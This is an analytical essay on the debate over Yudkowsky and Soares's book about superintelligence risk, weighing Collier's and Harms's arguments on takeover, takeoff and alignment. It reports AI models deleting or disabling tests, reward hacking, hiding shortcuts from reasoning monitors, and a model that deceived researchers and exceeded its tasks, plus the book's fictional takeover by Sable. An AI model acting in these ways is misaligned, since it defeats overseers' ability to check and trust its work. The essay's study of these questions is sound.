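The book settles two other disagreements about the plot. In the first version of her review, Collier said that an intelligence explosion plays a major role in it. On page 135, Sable considers radically improving itself but decides that it can't yet, because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem and can't ensure that a much smarter successor would share its goals. Harms writes in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that nothing like an intelligence explosion happens until Sable controls the planet, and that the authors deliberately wrote the story this way.

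Collier's original claim was wrong. She now says that fast takeoff plays a major role, which is easier to defend. Sable begins as a research model that Galvanic believes it can contain, and it needs only a night of thinking and some months of work to defeat humanity.

Sable's caution also answers part of Collier's question about loyalty, since Sable avoids creating successors whose goals might differ from its own. But on page 144 it makes AIs that are smarter than itself in narrow fields and still follow orders. Readers may ask why people couldn't build AIs like these and stop there, since they are close to the tamer kind of AI that Piper had in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that Sable is better at this than Galvanic's engineers, but the story doesn't show that people could never learn.

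The other disagreement is about nanotechnology. Collier made fun of the story for including "tiny molecular machines with the strength of diamond". The phrase is in the book, but Harms points out that these machines appear only after Sable has won. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares confirm that they deliberately wrote a takeover that doesn't need the machines, though they expect a real superintelligence to invent something at least as powerful. They argue that living cells are already full of tiny machines, and that an engineer can reach designs evolution can't, because evolution works only through small changes that are each useful on their own.

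### How much a clever AI could do without experiments

The biology in the story is harder to set aside because the takeover relies on it. Collier argued that conquering the world takes more than raw intelligence, and that an AI's biological designs might fail because it had too little data or its simulations weren't accurate enough. She said the biologists she asked were all extremely sceptical that anyone could do such work without many rounds of experiments, which would take a long time to set up. She suspected that persuasion and prediction have similar limits. Collier didn't name the biologists and acknowledged that they might be wrong, but thought the point was "certainly not obvious enough to go without saying".

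In their supplement, under *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast. They argue that this comparison is too pessimistic, because thinking can reduce the need for tests. A clever enough AI could learn more from old data, find quicker tests, run many at once, or build something that works whichever of its guesses is right.

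One of their examples is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers took more than three years to test it on new data (the supplement mistakenly says eight), but careful thinkers already had good reason to believe it, because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory didn't. Another is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early after improved methods let researchers map most of the genome in its last two years.

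The genome project is a better comparison for Sable than Einstein, and a less encouraging one. The researchers got much faster, but the project still took thirteen years instead of the planned fifteen. An AI that thought thousands of times faster would presumably save more time, though it isn't clear how much. Einstein needed few observations because his theory is simple and general, while understanding a living body depends on a huge number of particular facts that nobody can work out from first principles.

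One LessWrong commenter instead proposed that people stop worrying about intelligence and think about capabilities in general. An AI can also gain money, equipment and control over other resources, and use them to gain more. On this view, most of what Collier said about intelligence still holds, and an AI's success depends partly on whether people let it have those resources.

How long the delay would be remains an open question. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, argues that almost nobody tries to estimate how long an advanced AI would take to develop a particular technology, or what resources it would need.

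Testing many designs at once could shorten the delay. Suppose an AI designs proteins to bind to some target, and each design has an independent 10% chance of working. Laboratory tests would still be needed to find out which ones work. But a batch of twenty would have about an 88% chance of containing at least one that works, so one round of tests might replace many. Binding to a target would be only an early step towards something like a useful drug, and later steps may be much slower.

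### Sable's abilities in 2026

AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis fourteen months after the book came out. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and mathematicians failed to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day.

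According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler problem and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Sable, by contrast, worked alone through the night. The proof makes Sable's mathematical talent look much less far-fetched than it did in 2025. It also shows that an AI can help with a problem this hard without hiding its ability or taking over the world, though another AI might still hide its ability.

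Hardly anyone can follow the proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to turn it into ordinary mathematics and ended up with more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". People can still trust the proof because Lean checks every step. Galvanic had no comparable way to check Sable's intentions, and nobody has yet built one for a real AI.

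## Has the book's argument learned from modern AI?

Collier's second charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares have ignored almost two decades of evidence. She traces their worldview to papers and blog posts from about 2005 to 2008, when Yudkowsky wrote about AIs coded by hand. He doubted that neural networks, which learn from data, would get far, and has since admitted he was wrong. All the leading AIs are now neural networks. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss them throughout the book but reach the same conclusions as before, so Collier calls their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". She thinks they cite facts about present AI when those facts help their case and otherwise rely on pure reason.

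Her main example is chapter two, where Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to have strange goals because they are "grown, not crafted". But Yudkowsky also expected strange goals in 2006, when he assumed engineers would craft AIs. By Collier's account, he thought then that an AI's values would change suddenly and drastically as it improved itself, and Soares still thought so in 2022. If that is the real argument, it doesn't matter how people built the original AI. She adds that growing AIs may even help, because companies grow them from human writing, which is full of human values.

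Collier makes a similar complaint about chapter five, where the authors answer people who hope that a superintelligence would spare humanity. These people suggest that it might find humans useful, trade with them, prefer some altered kind of human, keep them as pets, or not care enough to kill them. She points out that all of these suggestions had been raised and answered by 2008.

This is the weakest part of her charge. A good answer to the idea of humans as pets is still good when it's old, and Collier declines to say whether the answers are good. Their age matters only if people have since learned something relevant, as they arguably have about trade. In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans keep promises even when it doesn't benefit them, because a distaste for cheating evolved more easily than the ability to work out when cheating would benefit them. A review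 on the Bayesian Investor blog, *IABIED* (2025), replies that honour is mostly cultural, and that AIs are more likely to pick up culture than genetic instincts from their training data. The reviewer is still mildly pessimistic about deals with AIs, but has trouble respecting anyone who is more than 80% confident that such deals would fail.

### Two problems instead of one

In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms denies that Yudkowsky ever attributed all of the danger to an AI's values shifting as it improves itself. As Harms remembers it, the old argument was that nobody knew how to write down the right values, or how to write a procedure that would find them.

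He also reports that Yudkowsky has changed his view. Yudkowsky used to warn about near misses, such as an AI that cares about love and happiness but not about music and freedom, but now thinks present methods are too crude to get that close. An AI may learn something that resembles the intended goal in training, but what it wants most in new situations could be very different. For example, an AI trained to make users happy might learn to seek signs of approval, which a powerful AI could produce without any happy users.

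A LessWrong commenter explained more clearly what had changed by dividing the problem into two layers. The older one is that a mind may revise its goals as it learns to think better. People routinely do this, so it doesn't require an intelligence explosion. MIRI once hoped to solve this problem through careful design. The second layer came with deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks. When engineers grow a mind instead of designing it, they struggle to give it the intended goals at all. The commenter also recalled, but couldn't find, a remark by Yudkowsky to the effect that deep learning's success was slightly good news because some AIs reason in readable words, and very bad news because the rest is inscrutable.

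This argument answers much of Collier's charge. Suppose someone gave humanity a 10% chance of solving the first problem, and now gives it a 20% chance of solving the second. If people must solve both, the chance of success falls from 10% to 2%. Someone who reasons this way has learned from deep learning and become more pessimistic for a new reason. The argument also gives chapter two a purpose, since the way people build an AI determines whether they face one problem or both.

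But the reply leaves out evidence that might raise the 20%, most obviously that models are trained on human text. A model can predict what a kind person would write without being kind, much as a novelist can write dialogue for a murderer. So training on human text doesn't guarantee human goals, but it could make them more likely. Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, says the book's supplement deals with this exhaustively. One LessWrong reader who shares the authors' pessimism was less satisfied with the book itself. This reader found the objection intuitively reasonable and thought a proper answer would take a more advanced sequel.

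The Bayesian Investor reviewer suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares have adopted a newer picture of AI but still reason within the old one. They used to describe an AI's values as a utility function, a single formula that ranks every possible outcome. A formula picked from the enormous number of possible ones seems almost certain to be alien. The reviewer thinks *shard theory*, which treats values as a collection of partly conflicting drives that build up during training, better describes how existing AIs get their values. The reviewer considers both models useful, but they lead to different guesses about what an AI will want.

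### Does it matter how people build the AI?

Sabien made a different argument on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Speaking for himself, he said that Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would build a superintelligence, and that Yudkowsky's guesses about methods never mattered to the larger argument. Sabien argued that any system able to end wars or take people to the stars would be extremely hard to make safe, and that deep learning only makes this harder. He compared the situation to playing Stockfish, a very strong chess program that anyone can predict will win, even though nobody can predict its moves.

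One critic objected that Sabien was defending a weaker claim than the book's. The critic found it reasonable to say that superintelligence will be hard to make safe, but argued that an unsafe AI might not kill everyone, might make a deal with humanity, or might care about nothing and work as a tool. The critic said that one has to know how the actual machines work to rule these out. Another critic said that the whole debate depends on whether deep learning differs from human thinking in a way that makes extinction almost certain. Sabien replied that current AIs already show the deception, hacking and unexpected drives that MIRI had predicted for years.

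The critics are right that Sabien's main argument can't prove there will be a contest between a superintelligence and humanity. People can be sure that Stockfish will win because they know it is trying to beat them. A superintelligence might well win any contest with humanity, but whether there will be one depends on its goals, which depend partly on how people train it. Sabien's point about deception and hacking is a better reply to Collier because it appeals to evidence from present systems. That evidence supports the claim that AIs will be misaligned, but gives much less support to the claim that they will kill everyone.

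The second critic had claimed from memory that as late as 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules. Someone produced a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky said that such systems would not become generally intelligent "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon". In January 2026 the critic looked up the old conversations and withdrew the claim, calling the memory unreliable. Yudkowsky was wrong about neural networks, but he hadn't favoured symbolic AI, the main alternative, either.

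Collier anticipated the reply that architecture doesn't matter, and asked why the book then spends so much time on it. Harms answered that readers know ChatGPT, that the details show Yudkowsky and Soares understand modern AI, and that the same details show how little anyone understands about what happens inside it. He denied that the two think present systems can teach nothing, since they fill the book with examples and call the researchers who study the insides of AIs "heroes".

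He is right about that, and Collier overstated her case. But most of his examples illustrate the same point, that people understand too little. A book that had learned from present AI in Collier's sense would also identify the successes that had made its authors more hopeful. A MIRI employee commenting on Harms's post comes closer to this, calling the evidence from current AIs a mix of promising and scary that shouldn't change anyone's mind very much.

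### Sydney and the bet

In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, told the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife and flew into a jealous rage when he refused. Yudkowsky and Soares cite this as an example of AI growing into alien shapes. Collier replies that a jealous ex-girlfriend is not alien, and that companies have since learned to prevent such behaviour. When she wrote, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and open hostility like Sydney's was "vanishingly rare".

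Harms doubted that Collier knew Sydney's motives. A model can write like a jealous person without anything like jealousy causing it to. This is a fair reply, but it applies equally to Yudkowsky and Soares, who can't tell from Roose's conversation that the motive was alien.

Harms disputed that companies had fixed the problem and listed other failures. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had called itself MechaHitler. Some users had developed delusions in long conversations with chatbots, and coding models were quietly disabling the tests meant to check their work. He wrote that it was not a "well-known fact" that anyone had solved alignment for present models, and offered Collier a bet on it, which a survey of researchers would decide.

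Collier had said that present techniques do "a reasonably good job" on behaviour like Sydney's, and in the same passage agreed that they might not work on more capable systems. She had not said that anyone had solved alignment. When a commenter pointed this out, Harms accepted the correction and said he regretted letting his anger turn into "snark". The commenter thought Harms should have granted her point about Sydney and then argued that the techniques were failing elsewhere. Another commenter gave an example, reporting that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code typically ignored clear instructions several times in half an hour of use, for instance by deleting tests it couldn't pass.

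In the same thread, Collier went further and said she couldn't think of many cases in which people had failed to align an existing AI because the technical problem was too hard. Developers had fixed Sydney and MechaHitler, and she thought they could fix most of the rest with a little work. A commenter offered *reward hacking*, in which an AI finds a way to score well without doing the task, as a counterexample. The commenter said companies knew before release that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did this, but couldn't stop it in time, even though it caused problems for customers. Collier thought the companies could have solved it if they had made it a priority.

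Yudkowsky and Soares compare researchers who are optimistic about alignment to alchemists. Collier objects that real alchemists kept careful laboratory notes and were often scientists too. Harms replies that the comparison is about knowing many procedures but few general principles, which was a fair description of alignment in 2025 regardless of how careful the alchemists' notes were.

### Why chatbots flatter people

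*Sycophancy* is the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with their mistakes. Collier says that flattery keeps people engaged and makes money, and calls this a "very comprehensible reason" for sycophancy. The MIRI employee, who had spent months studying sycophancy, replied that nobody knows this to be the cause. According to the leading theory, models flatter because companies train them on human ratings, and people tend to rate flattery highly. The employee argued that even this theory has only mixed support, citing *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023).

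Sharma and colleagues studied five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five praised a piece of writing more when the user claimed to like it. They often gave up correct answers when a user expressed doubt, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. To look for the cause, the researchers used GPT-4 to label the differences between answers in 15,000 pairs that people had compared. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though people also preferred truthful answers.

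The researchers then tested the *preference model* behind Claude 2, a program that scores answers during training by imitating human and AI judgments. In one test, they generated up to 32 answers to each question and kept the one that scored highest. As they chose from more answers, biased feedback increased, but the assistant became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. If the preference model simply rewarded sycophancy, all three should have increased. During Claude 2's actual training, the assistant gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often, but did not adopt their wrong answers more often. It was already sycophantic when this stage of training began.

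The commenter was right to call this mixed, but it is less damaging to the theory than it looks. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences should make sycophancy worse. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that grows with its score, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Let *p* be the share of answers that agree with a user's false belief before training, and let *a* and *c* be the average weights of the agreeing and correcting answers. The share afterwards is

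*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*)

If *p* is 20%, *a* is 1.5 and *c* is 1, the share rises to about 27%. If *a* is smaller than *c*, it falls. So the same preference model can increase one kind of sycophancy and reduce another, as Sharma and colleagues found. The theory also requires the model to agree with false beliefs some of the time at the start, because if *p* is zero it stays at zero. If *p* is 1%, it rises only to about 1.5%. The theory doesn't explain where that initial sycophancy came from.

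Newer data suggest that human ratings are only part of the cause. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, examined three sets of human ratings and separated agreement with false or doubtful claims from agreement that the user deserved. In the set that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In another, called Community Alignment, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points. Raters' preference for agreeable answers was often strongest when the user was right. But when users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers, made false moral or interpersonal claims, agreeable answers had an advantage of 23.4 points.

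Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two further causes of sycophancy. A small model agreed inappropriately about three points more often when trained with AI judges that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than with judges that de-emphasised them. The researchers had selected these values because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Placing a profile of the user just before the question also raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models, without further training.

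None of these researchers measured engagement or profit, so they haven't tested Collier's explanation directly. Shapira and colleagues do cite OpenAI, which blamed a sycophantic release on giving too much weight to short-term signals of what users liked. That is close to Collier's explanation. But a company's reason for rewarding flattery is different from a motive inside the model. A model might flatter because it predicts what pleases people, because it imitates agreeable writing, or for some other reason, and these could lead to very different behaviour in a more capable AI. Collier has a sensible account of why people end up with flattering chatbots, but it can't show that the chatbots' goals are familiar.

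### The evidence from 2026

By 2026 companies had much better evidence than Sydney's behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often but kept taking them, and the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. In separate tests, Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring when given the chance, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

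Yudkowsky and Soares could have predicted the first result. They write that it is easier to stop an AI from expressing a skill than to remove the skill, and the penalty removed the model's admissions more effectively than its shortcuts. The result also threatens the one piece of good news that Yudkowsky reportedly saw in deep learning, readable reasoning, which is of little use if training teaches a model to leave things out. Collier could have predicted the result too. Hiding whatever gets punished is not alien behavior, and Google noticed the problem, measured it and drew a practical lesson, which is how gradualists expect people to learn.

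The other case is harder for Collier. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and tried to go beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October.

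OpenAI caught the problem and held the model back, as Collier would hope. But the company had a strong commercial reason to fix the model and evidently couldn't do so in time for the launch. Laziness or low priority can't easily explain that, which weakens her claim that developers rarely fail because alignment is technically hard. GPT-6.1 Astra should also concern both people who find any strange behaviour alarming and those who worry mainly about scheming and deception, two groups Collier had distinguished in her exchange with the commenters.

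It still falls well short of what the book predicts. The Bayesian Investor review quotes MacAskill's complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares often blur two meanings of misalignment: an AI sometimes failing to do what its makers intended, and an AI trying hard to take power from humanity whenever it can. The reports about GPT-6.1 Astra clearly describe the first. Lying to researchers would help an AI that was trying to take power, but an AI might also lie to get a better mark on a test.

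If Collier is right, what companies learn from one model should make the next more honest, even in situations its makers didn't train it for. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect bad behaviour to become rarer in tests but continue where nobody is checking. Both views are consistent with a model passing its tests, so OpenAI's November release of a successor called GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz recorded, is little evidence for either. Google could count the shortcuts its model didn't mention, so it must have had a way to find them without relying on the model's own account. Researchers would need a similar method for much more capable AIs to tell which side is right.
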